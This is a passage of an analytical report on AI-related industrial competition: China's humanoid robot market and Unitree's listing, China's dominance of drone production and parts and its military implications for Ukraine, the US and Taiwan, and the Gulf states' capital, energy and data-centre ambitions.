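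Governments in China have provided robot makers with both customers and money. According to Morgan Stanley, orders for humanoids in China in 2025 were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), and state-owned companies placed many of them. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators guide robots through tasks to record training data. These laboratories support research and are also customers for the robots.

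The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 extends this support. It lists embodied AI among the industries of the future and promises ways to increase their funding and share their risks. The plan steers Chinese AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of economic growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Kyle Chan says embodied AI is also a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

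The same policies can lead companies to build more manufacturing capacity than demand supports. In 2025, the Chinese government publicly warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots because sales and practical uses were lagging behind the number of companies.

### Who buys the humanoids and what they do

Most of the customers are Chinese, with China accounting for over 85% of demand in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. The industry alliance had estimated that about 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025, and only about 9% of the total went to North America. The United States now generally refuses to give new foreign-made robots the radio approval they need to be imported or sold. Because North America took so few of China's humanoids, the rule will probably do the industry as a whole little harm for now, although it closes off a market where many research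 laboratories buy.

The robots' uses are more contested, and the two market counts seem to conflict. Smart Analytics Global reports that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint attributes over 60% to performance, entertainment, research and the production of training data combined, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

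Counterpoint's last three groups add up to 37%. Smart Analytics Global's figure is 70%, so it must count as commercial many of the robots that Counterpoint places under entertainment or data production, such as one that a rental company hires out to dance at a shopping centre. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for testing the view, which concerns output rather than how many buyers are businesses.

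By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses worldwide in six months. At the 2025 rate, Chinese factories alone would have installed over 170,000 ordinary industrial robots in that time. Some of the 4,000 humanoids are likely to be in trials. As humanoid.guide points out, shipments don't show how many robots are in sustained industrial work, and nobody publishes that count.

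Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue and industrial uses only about 9%, according to eWeek. Most of the industrial revenue came from robots that greet visitors and guide them round company premises, and Live in the Future quotes Unitree's prospectus as putting tour-guide work at 50 to 70% of the industrial total. That leaves roughly 3 to 5% of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection. If those robots sold at the company's average price, they numbered perhaps 150 to 250 of the 5,500 that Unitree shipped in 2025.

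Live in the Future itself gives a higher estimate of 660 to 1,100 robots, but it assumes that research and education took 60% of the units and industry took the rest. The revenue figures suggest a smaller number. Unitree is also a weak example of industrial use, because it specialises in research customers, whereas AgiBot and UBTECH sell more to manufacturers.

Technical limits explain much of this pattern. Unitree admits that its humanoids lack the dexterity to pour water or plug in a cable. According to Tech Buzz China, many of Unitree's videos show robots that a person is controlling remotely. A cleaning service in Beijing sends out a robot that can fold clothes and sort shoes, but a human cleaner comes with it. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told the Associated Press that humanoids are costly to make, fragile, and dependent on highly structured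 surroundings.

Factories offer such surroundings, but they also have cheaper alternatives. Mechanical arms can already do many repetitive jobs on a production line, so a humanoid has to be useful for tasks that arms cannot do. Unitree's robot dogs are more established in commercial use. Power companies, oil companies and the steelmaker Baowu use them to inspect substations, chemical parks and underground mines, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The robot dogs support the view better than the humanoids do, because they replace people in dangerous places, which gives buyers an obvious reason to pay for them.

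### Foreign chips and software

Chinese makers depend on other countries more for the models and chips that control a robot than for its body. Kyle Chan names the American organisations Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind as having the best models for controlling robots. Unitree, a Chinese maker, has offered the research version of its G1 robot with an Nvidia computer on board.

Training the control models also takes data-centre chips, which China lacks. In the third quarter of 2026, Unitree's research and development spending rose 250% to 127 million yuan, mainly because of AI models and computing resources, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that AI models were the company's largest area of investment in both money and staff. The world's best-known humanoid maker is therefore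 investing most in AI models, where the United States is ahead. That supports the first view as much as the second, although Unitree spends a tiny amount compared with American laboratories.

### The makers' reply and Unitree's listing

The makers say their critics are judging an industry in its first years of mass production. The industrial share is rising by both counts, and several companies can name factories that use their robots. AgiBot has groups of its wheeled G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and at Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot says its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies across more than ten cities.

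Orders are also growing. UBTECH raised its 2026 shipment target for Walker S factory robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so to meet the target it would have to ship about four times as many in the second half. Forecasts for the whole industry also call for caution. In its report on 2025, Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. The comparable share in the first half of 2026 was about 18%, and the firm now expects industry and services to overtake entertainment and research "over the next five years".

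A stronger argument is that robots in lobbies and laboratories help bring robots into factories. They give makers a reason to expand production, which lowers costs, and they can record data for training better control models. Morgan Stanley compares China's humanoid industry to its electric-car industry ten years ago. The comparison partly fits, because Chinese electric cars also relied on state support before they sold well abroad. But early electric cars could already carry passengers, while most humanoids can't yet do the work that would justify buying them in large numbers. Robots that greet visitors also record little data on factory tasks such as assembling a gearbox.

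Unitree's listing on the Shanghai stock exchange on 19 August 2026 gave robot makers their best financial evidence. The company made a profit of 278 million yuan on revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan in 2025, while most of its rivals were losing money. Its shares sold at 150.80 yuan in the offering and opened at 1,100 yuan. The next day they opened about 15% lower after Wang said that robots could not yet do factory work on a large scale, according to a headline in Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026).

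The shares fell to 404 yuan in mid-October and recovered to 696 yuan by 28 October, when the market valued Unitree at about 281 billion yuan, or roughly 165 times its 2025 revenue. That valuation reflects investors' hopes for humanoids, and the results Unitree published the same day are better evidence of how the robots are used now. Third-quarter revenue grew 70% from a year earlier, but net profit fell 17% as research costs rose. Caixin wrote that the robots still serve mainly performances and research and have not reached production sites on a large scale. Unitree warned shareholders that slower commercialisation could hurt its earnings and share price.

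## China's position in drones and what it means for military AI

China's drone industry is older and far larger than its humanoid robot industry. China exported more than 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, about 25% more than a year earlier, according to customs data in 蕃新聞's *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026). Humanoid makers worldwide shipped around 20,000 robots in the same period. Armies also use small drones in huge numbers, so the Chinese factories that dominate the civilian market could matter in a war. Whether those factories would give China an advantage in military AI depends on what a drone needs besides an airframe.

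### China's share and DJI's place in it

Most estimates of China's share of the world drone market fall between 75% and 90%, but they cover different products. 蕃新聞 gives more than 80% for civilian and commercial drones in 2026, but takes the figure from a Russian website. Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, gives about 80% for multirotors, which hover on several propellers, and counts parts as well as complete aircraft. The Ukrainian Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* puts China's share of world drone production at around 75%. According to Gigafact's *Does China dominate global drone markets?* (2025), the widely quoted "nearly 90%" comes from the research firm Drone Industry Insights and covers only the commercial market.

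DJI of Shenzhen accounts for much of China's strength in drones. It holds 70 to 85% of the consumer market, and eight of the ten leading drone brands are Chinese, according to a 2026 ranking on the Chinese news portal China.com. SCSP's *Commercial Drones* estimates that DJI makes 70 to 90% of the drones that consumers, businesses and public agencies use in the United States. These shares are outside estimates because DJI does not publish its total deliveries.

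### Airframes, parts and software

Assembling a small drone is the easiest step for another country to copy. The Snake Island Institute counted seven drone manufacturers in Ukraine in 2022 and more than 500 in 2024. Ukrainian workshops assembled 95% of the drones that the defence ministry supplied that year. China still leads in volume and cost, but a determined government can build an assembly industry within two years.

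China's lead in parts is much harder to erode. Drone motors need strong permanent magnets made from the rare earth metal neodymium. China produces about 90% of the world's neodymium, and one expert told Tollast that motors with non-Chinese magnets would come "at ten times the cost". Drone batteries also depend on China, which processes roughly two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite material used in battery anodes, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*.

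The flight controller is the circuit board that reads a drone's sensors and calculates how fast each motor should turn. In 2025, a Ukrainian supplier sold a Chinese flight controller with its matching speed controller for $70, while a comparable pair that met American defence rules cost about $180. Even the compliant boards may contain Chinese-made chips. In a 2024 American survey of 200 companies, 44% could not tell whether their products contained any.

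Western companies lead in a few specialised parts. CSIS lists gallium-nitride amplifiers, which strengthen radio signals, and the most sensitive infrared detectors. Only a handful of Western factories make them, and expanding those factories would take years.

Software is a more open contest, partly because drones need it for several different jobs. DJI is strong in the software that keeps a drone stable and easy to fly, which is one reason Ukrainian soldiers preferred its Mavic quadcopters to early American models. But they had to adapt it for combat. By one account, they modified DJI's firmware 40 times in two years, mainly to get around jamming and factory limits.

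American and Ukrainian companies have the best public record in software for navigating without GPS and following targets. In Texas and Kyiv, Auterion produces flight controllers with AI-assisted navigation, and the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics is developing software that can target infantry autonomously. Their lead may be smaller than it looks, because China keeps most of its military software secret. The computers that run such software are also easy to obtain. Some use Nvidia chips, but Russian drones have flown autonomously with the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese single-board computer. A shortage of data-centre chips therefore does little to stop drones from running small, already trained models.

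### Ukraine's output and its Chinese parts

Ukraine has built a large drone industry with its own assembly and software, using parts from China. In 2022 it made 3,000 to 5,000 drones and imported about 530,000, 97% of them from China. By 2025 it was producing up to 200,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month, according to a deputy defence minister cited by the Snake Island Institute. That rate equals 2.4 million a year. Pilots steer these small, fast drones through video goggles, usually to crash them into a target. Ukraine's defence minister said the country needed 400,000 unmanned systems of all kinds a month to compete with Russia.

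The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the beginning of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025 and 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to Ukrainian customs data. But Kullab (2026) warns in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* that many parts recorded as coming from Poland or the Czech Republic were very likely made in China. When the Snake Island Institute questioned 30 Ukrainian manufacturers in 2025, 29 were still importing from China.

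Ukraine has partly reduced its reliance on Chinese drone parts. Vyriy, which makes attack drones, bought nearly 90% of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80% from Ukrainian makers. Local suppliers can redesign a part within days when the enemy changes tactics, while foreign suppliers can take months. But Ukrainian makers still need imported magnets for their motors and imported cells for their battery packs. A 2023 law made this harder to fix by exempting finished components from import duty and value added tax while still taxing raw materials, so buying a complete Chinese motor could cost less than making one.

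Thermal cameras, which let pilots attack at night, are the hardest part to replace. Ukraine needs about 4 million thermal sensors a year, while Europe makes around 600,000, according to an executive at the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems. The lenses use germanium, which China has in abundance. Ukrainian companies design the rest of the camera, but the executive told Kullab that there is no camera without the remaining 5 percent.

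Kyiv has reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union rules to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) and Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*. European governments that want to reduce their own dependence on China are thus allowing Ukraine to keep buying from it.

### China's limits on drones and parts

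China has tightened its limits in steps, moving from complete drones to the parts inside them.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | DJI suspends direct sales to Ukraine and Russia |
| Mid-2023 | The government bans exports of heavier long-range drones to both countries |
| September 2023 | Exporters need licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, targeting lasers and radio equipment |
| December 2023 | Controls extend to lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
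| September 2024 | Controls extend to flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras |
| December 2024 | China withholds batteries from the American drone maker Skydio |
| By November 2025 | China restricts germanium and limits or scrutinises Ukraine's purchases of magnets |

The limits have raised prices and slowed deliveries. Ukrainian manufacturers said in early 2024 that some components had tripled in price, and 40% of the manufacturers in the Snake Island survey reported delays in deliveries from China. Manufacturers can avoid many of the rules by buying through intermediaries in Poland, Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. Vyriy's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, said that this added only 1 to 2% to prices and that delays were a bigger problem. The price rises therefore seem to have come mostly from shortages of particular parts.

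Russia depends on Chinese parts even more than Ukraine does, but it has had better access to them. Chinese companies sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024, according to the Snake Island Institute. Russian buyers have also bought whole factories, including a Chinese plant that made 100,000 motors a month. The founder of the Ukrainian company TAF was negotiating for the plant's full output when they bought it. China's foreign ministry says it takes a "prudent and responsible" approach to military exports.

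Ukraine's drone output grew enormously while these limits were tightening, so they have not yet given China the power to stop Ukrainian production. A complete cut-off would be harder to withstand. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts might make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by about as much. At the 2025 rate, a 60% cut would leave Ukraine with about 80,000 FPV drones a month, and only if Western suppliers could deliver enough parts for that many.

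The same pressure works on an American company, Skydio. China stopped battery exports to Skydio because it cooperated with Taiwan, and the company had to ration batteries, according to the Washington research institute CEPA.

### How much AI the drones carry

Human pilots fly most of Ukraine's FPV drones by radio. Jamming can cut the radio link, often in the last seconds before impact, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. Terminal guidance, the most common military use of AI on small drones, addresses this problem. The pilot chooses a target, flies the drone towards it and marks it on the video image. A small onboard computer then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails.

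According to Tollast, only a small percentage of the tactical drones in the war had terminal guidance in late 2025, because computer-vision software is difficult to train. FPV missions typically succeeded about 30% of the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Terminal guidance also reduces the skill a pilot needs, which matters to an army that has to train thousands of pilots.

Fibre-optic drones offer another way to avoid jamming, without AI. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the controls, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine also relies on China for this cable, and Ukrainian buyers have lost orders to higher Russian bids.

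AI guidance became more common in American purchases in 2026. The Californian company Neros won an order for 14,000 drones with a design called the Archer AI, which can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. The US military can therefore buy this ability in bulk, though the order is little evidence of how often the guidance works against a moving or camouflaged target.

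### American limits on Chinese drones

The United States began its restrictions on Chinese drones with its own military. A law passed for the 2020 budget year bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras, camera mounts or operating software. CEPA reports that some models on the Pentagon's approved list, known as Blue UAS, still contain Chinese motors, sensors and circuit boards. The law does not name motors or batteries, so a drone can comply and still depend on China for the parts hardest to replace.

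Later measures affected civilian buyers. In April 2025 the United States raised total import duties on Chinese drones to about 170%. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, then barred new foreign models. In March 2026 it exempted four foreign drones, but not those of DJI or its Chinese rival Autel, according to the trade site Robotics Press. DJI is challenging the ban in court. Members of the public have also written to the government in support of the Chinese drones, according to *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026).

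China's drone exports to the United States fell by about 40% in the first half of 2026, 蕃新聞 reports. They probably did not fall further because the FCC's ban still allows sales of models the agency had already approved. China's total drone exports still rose, with demand growing in Pakistan, Malaysia, Germany and the Philippines. The US restrictions have protected American makers at home without shrinking the Chinese industry, which still sells enough drones to keep its parts cheap.

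### The Pentagon's bulk purchases

The Pentagon is trying to create a similar volume by placing large orders. Its Drone Dominance programme, launched in December 2025 with a planned $1 billion, holds competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the drones, and the companies with the best scores get the largest orders. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second and wants over 200,000 by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

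The competition has attracted many companies, and the drones have improved. The qualifying round for the second Gauntlet drew 49 companies with 79 designs, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). All 11 models tested at long distance in the second Gauntlet flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first flew 10. Officials said the newer drones were cheaper and relied more on American suppliers. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range contest and an order for 8,000 drones. It had already developed an interceptor for Ukraine, so some lessons of that war are reaching American products.

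The gap in volume remains very wide.

| Measure | Date or period | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, all types | First half of 2026 | Over 2.4 million |
| Ukrainian FPV production | 2025 | Up to 200,000 a month |
| Output of three leading American multirotor makers | July 2025 | About 48,000 a year |
| Pentagon purchases after the first two Gauntlets | 2026 | About 90,000, ordered or planned |
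| Pentagon target | By 2027 | Over 200,000 |

The whole American target equals about two weeks of Chinese drone exports at the 2026 rate, or one month of Ukrainian FPV production. The Ukrainian comparison is fairer because Chinese exports include many light consumer models that would make poor weapons.

American drones are also much more expensive than those built with Chinese parts. If the Pentagon buys 200,000 drones for $1 billion, each will cost $5,000 on average. The US Army's budget request for 2026 priced a set of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. Some Ukrainian drones with Chinese parts cost several hundred dollars. An American executive told Tollast that matching such a price without Chinese components would require far larger production. The Pentagon's orders may bring costs down, but an army that expects to lose thousands of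 drones a day would struggle to pay even half the current American price.

### Converting civilian factories in wartime

One argument that China's market share brings military strength is that factories making civilian drones can also make military ones. Ukraine has shown that civilian designs are easy to convert. Its bomber drones are closely modeled on agricultural ones, and both Russian and Ukrainian bombers use motors that a Shenzhen company built for crop-spraying drones. China had an estimated 251,000 agricultural drones at work in 2024. The motors in the heaviest models can also power drones that intercept other drones.

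Tollast cites a report that China ordered a million small attack drones for delivery by 2026. If the report is correct, the order is five times the Pentagon's target, though less than half of what Ukraine makes in a year.

Civilian drone factories do not supply the explosives, secure radios and trained pilots that armed drones need. Early in the war in Ukraine, Russian forces could use DJI's AeroScope device to locate Ukrainians flying DJI drones, until Ukraine altered the software. A British officer told Tollast that FPV drones may have a high rate of accidents and failures because they are hard to fly. China could produce millions of airframes faster than it could train people to fly them, which gives it a strong reason to develop autonomy.

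China's control over parts may be a greater advantage than its drone output. In a war with the United States, China could stop sending magnets, battery materials and motors to its opponents on the first day, while new magnet and battery plants elsewhere would take years to build. Stockpiles would reduce the effect, and American forces rely on many weapons that contain few of these parts.

### Jamming, distance and doctrine

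Jamming reduces the value of numbers. A force with a million radio-controlled drones can lose most of them to good electronic warfare, and how many get through then depends on their software or fiber-optic control cables. China makes the cable and the cheap computers, but it has not fought a war of this kind, while Ukraine and Russia have years of experience in changing their drones whenever the other side changes its jammers.

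Military thinkers also disagree about how far Ukraine's methods apply elsewhere. Both governments said in late 2024 that drones caused over 70% of losses on each side. But both armies turned to drones partly because they were short of artillery shells and neither controlled the air. General Pierre Schill, head of the French army, called the drones' success "a moment in history". Destroying one heavily protected Russian tank in July 2025 reportedly took 60 drones, although together they probably cost less than one $250,000 long-range guided missile.

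Distance matters most in a war over Taiwan. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, far beyond the 15 kilometres that American FPV drones flew in the second Gauntlet. Small drones would therefore help Taiwan's defenders more than an invader, because the defenders could wait for ships and troops to approach, while the invader would have to carry its drones across. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has proposed filling the strait with unmanned systems to create a "hellscape" for a Chinese fleet. China's small drones would become more useful once its troops had landed, or if larger aircraft and ships launched them near the coast.

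Drones that can cross the strait on their own differ from quadcopters and are closer to the ones Iran has used against Gulf data centres. In November 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $500 million for one-way attack drones that can find their targets despite jamming (Faisal, 2026, *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones*). It will pay up to $130,000 per drone for ranges of 20 to 600 nautical miles and up to $250,000 for longer ranges. DJI's dominance in quadcopters is weaker evidence of China's position in this class, where engines and warheads matter more than consumer electronics.

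### Chinese military swarms

In a true swarm, drones share information and divide tasks among themselves without a pilot for each one. A light show with thousands of drones is not a swarm in this sense, because each drone follows a preplanned path. Swarms would suit China especially well because they would let a few operators use the large numbers of drones its factories can make.

Public evidence of Chinese military swarms consists mainly of demonstrations. The state-owned electronics group CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and one of its institutes released footage in 2020 of a truck launching drones in quick succession from tubes. Neither demonstration showed the drones operating under heavy jamming or telling real targets from decoys.

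China's armed forces reveal little, so Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, looks for signs of their plans in the work of civilian drone companies and research institutes. This method can identify technology that the military might adopt, but not how much of it soldiers already have. China's civilian industry makes large drone swarms affordable, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether Chinese software is good enough to use them in combat.

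## The view that capital and energy make the Gulf a third centre

The Gulf states make few robots or drones and have not trained a frontier model. The case for them rests on money, electricity and places to build, which AI companies elsewhere are short of. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), written for the Baker Institute at Rice University in Texas, makes this case. Alexander finished a first draft in February 2026, days before the war with Iran began, and kept his main conclusion when he revised it. *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) goes further, arguing that the region could become a "third major global node" of compute after the United States and China. Soliman wrote it for the Middle East Institute in Washington with support from the General Catalyst Institute, and he also works for an advisory firm that deals in technology and energy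 policy.

### Money, power and quick decisions

The Gulf states sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, or 13% of their combined economic output, according to Alexander. Their sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion. Most Western and Asian governments are in debt and can add little to private spending on data centres. At the price Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, 5% of the Gulf funds' assets would pay for six or seven 1-gigawatt data centres, including their chips.

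That is a lot for a region of about 60 million people, but less by the standards of the AI industry. The biggest American technology companies are spending $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, more than twice the total the whole Gulf sent abroad in 2024. Gulf capital could finance a third centre, but could not match the United States.

Alexander argues that Gulf electricity is cheap, reliable and quick to expand. State-owned companies run most of the generation and the grid, so a developer can sign one long contract and know its costs. In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, began building a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with a 19-gigawatt-hour battery, due for completion in 2027. The government originally planned to use the plant to make hydrogen for export but has since assigned it mainly to data centres.

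Developers also meet almost no local resistance in the Gulf. Alexander says this is because data centres do not affect the subsidised prices households pay for electricity, and because political protest is rare. In the United States, local campaigns have stopped or delayed dozens of projects.

Gulf rulers can also decide quickly. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Builders were clearing land less than four weeks later. Alexander admits that rulers with such concentrated power can also put money into unproductive projects or reverse a policy overnight.

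Kuwait has similar resources to its neighbours but had no national AI strategy until 2024, and Alexander says it lags substantially. He thinks oil money and cheap power would not have been enough in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh either without rulers who cared about AI. The view therefore applies mainly to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with Qatar some way behind.

### How Gulf funds invest in AI

Even when oil and gas revenue falls, sovereign wealth funds can invest cash from dividends and asset sales. Four state investors make most of the region's large AI deals.

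Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, created MGX with G42, the AI company that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed controls. MGX invests only in AI and related technology and aims for a portfolio of $100 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company, the fund and the state are hard to separate. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has about $900 billion and set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and models. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) launched a similar company, Qai, that December.

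The funds rarely publish the size of individual investments. Alexander compiled the following stakes in the leading American laboratories, mainly from company announcements and press reports.

| Company | Gulf investor | Date | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mubadala | March 2024 | 5.3% for $500 million |
| Anthropic | QIA and MGX | After Anthropic sought Gulf money in 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | MGX | October 2024 | Company valued at $157 billion |
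| xAI | Investors from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi | November 2024 | Company valued at $50 billion |
| xAI | Saudi Arabia | January 2026 | 1.2% for $3 billion |

Mubadala bought its Anthropic shares from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, for about a tenth of their early-2026 price. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so Gulf investors' stakes in xAI have presumably become SpaceX shares. Alexander estimates that the investors' holdings in the major AI companies are together worth tens of billions of dollars.

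Gulf investors have also put money into American data centres and power plants. MGX helped found Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and has pledged tens of billions of dollars to American sites. In October 2025 MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined a group that bought Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Alexander credits Aligned with 5 gigawatts of capacity, several times what the Gulf has at home, though the figure probably includes planned sites. The Dubai property developer Damac has promised at least $20 billion for another 2 gigawatts in the United States, and an Abu Dhabi fund plans to invest up to $12.5 billion in power for American data centres.

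These holdings make the Gulf richer if AI succeeds, but they complicate the idea of a third centre because the money MGX spends in Texas adds to American compute. The UAE's agreement with Washington requires some of this spending, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* pairs the Abu Dhabi site with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites.

Gulf capital has limits at home too. Before the war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE government to run surpluses of $158 billion over five years. The five-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price per gigawatt. The UAE does not have to pay for the whole campus, and its funds have other income, but the comparison explains why both national champions are looking for outside investors. An adviser quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) said PIF has told the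 companies it owns to draw less on state money. Humain wants to list its shares by 2029 and is trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to keep its access to advanced chips.

### What a minority stake controls

A shareholder with a few per cent of a private company normally receives a share of the gains, some financial information and a vote too small to decide anything. The shareholder gets the model's weights, reserved computing time or a say over which countries may use the technology only if a separate contract grants them.

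Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a special Class F share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the trust that Anthropic created to oversee it. An outside investor with a 5% stake has far less control.

An investor can still influence a company that badly needs its money. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, once objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries, but in 2025 he told staff that without Middle Eastern capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Gulf funds had no control over Anthropic, but its need for their capital led it to change its policy.

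That influence has probably weakened. Mowshowitz reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion from all its investors and still held $131 billion, and a public listing would let investors everywhere buy its shares. But according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, the filing also shows $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. If the autumn's fall in AI shares continues and other investors withdraw, a state fund willing to wait for returns could become valuable again.

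Humain plans to benefit more directly from small stakes through a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion. The fund will back only companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ staff in the country. Humain can impose this condition more easily on a young company than on OpenAI.

Owning data centres gives more control than owning shares in a laboratory. The group that bought Aligned owns the whole company and can choose its tenants and sites. But its Gulf members share those decisions with their partners, the buildings are subject to American law, and a US government committee reviews foreign purchases of sensitive businesses. Soliman lists uncertainty about that committee's rules among the obstacles to further Gulf investment.

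### The electricity bill of a 1-gigawatt site

The value of cheap power depends on electricity's share of total costs. A site with 1 gigawatt of IT power, running at full capacity all year, uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours for computing. Because of cooling and other overheads, Gulf data centres draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the servers, compared with a world average of 1.54, according to Uptime Institute figures cited by Alexander. The difference comes mostly from the Gulf's hot climate.

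| Case | Price per kWh | Units drawn per unit of computing | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, at a near-record solar price | 1.1 cents | 1.8 | $0.17 billion |
| Gulf, assumed delivered price | 3 cents | 1.8 | $0.47 billion |
| Elsewhere, assumed delivered price | 7 cents | 1.54 | $0.94 billion |

The solar price is the only actual price in the table. It comes from the Najran project in Saudi Arabia, which won a state contract in October 2025. In the same round, a wind project set a world-record low of 1.3 cents. Both prices are for electricity at the plant. A data centre also has to pay for the grid, and for batteries or gas because solar panels stop producing at sunset. The 3-cent figure includes a rough allowance for these extra costs. The 7-cent figure is an illustrative price for a large industrial customer in another country.

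On these assumptions, a Gulf site saves about $0.47 billion a year, half the bill. Heat reduces the Gulf's advantage but would cancel it only if the Gulf price rose to 6 cents. New AI data centres typically draw about 1.3 units, but using that ratio for both places changes the saving by only about $16 million. Real sites also run below full capacity, which lowers both bills.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, so a year of cheaper electricity recovers only a little over 1% of the investment. If capital costs 8% a year, leaving the finished site idle for eight weeks would cancel a year's savings on power. In the Carnegie model of American data centres, a year's delay also did more damage than a doubling of electricity prices.

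Speed is therefore the stronger half of the energy argument, but the record is mixed. Carnegie estimates that, even before the war, large data centres in the UAE went from approval to first operation only two months faster than American ones. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE took 18 months from land clearing to completion. OpenAI's smaller first phase in Abilene, Texas, was running within 13 months. A similar Emirati data centre in Ajman fell more than a year behind schedule, according to Epoch AI. Gulf governments can promise land, permits and power sooner than most American states, but they haven't shown that they build faster than the best American developers.

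The claim that Gulf energy is abundant also needs some qualification. At full size, the 5-gigawatt campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country would have to build most of that supply. Masdar's battery could power a site drawing 1.8 gigawatts for about ten and a half hours, roughly a night, but the campus would need several such plants.

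Part of the low price is also a subsidy. Alexander notes that Gulf governments have traditionally sold gas to power stations well below market prices. When they could have exported that gas, they effectively pay part of the data centre's bill through lost income. Solar power avoids this loss, which is one reason the Masdar plant matters more to the argument than the gas.

### Announced and operating capacity

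The Gulf's largest projects are years from the size their owners announce.

| Project | Announced | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW | First 200 MW built, commissioning under way |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | 4 GW | Layout under review |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | 100 MW under construction on the Red Sea, 100 MW out to tender in Riyadh |
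| Qai, Qatar | $20 billion joint venture | Partnership announced in December 2025 |

Stargate UAE is the first part of the 5-gigawatt campus, although Soliman and others use the name for the whole campus. OpenAI said in 2025 that 200 megawatts would go live in 2026. Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November 2026, shows no operating compute there and projects 200 megawatts for December, but its latest satellite image is a year old.

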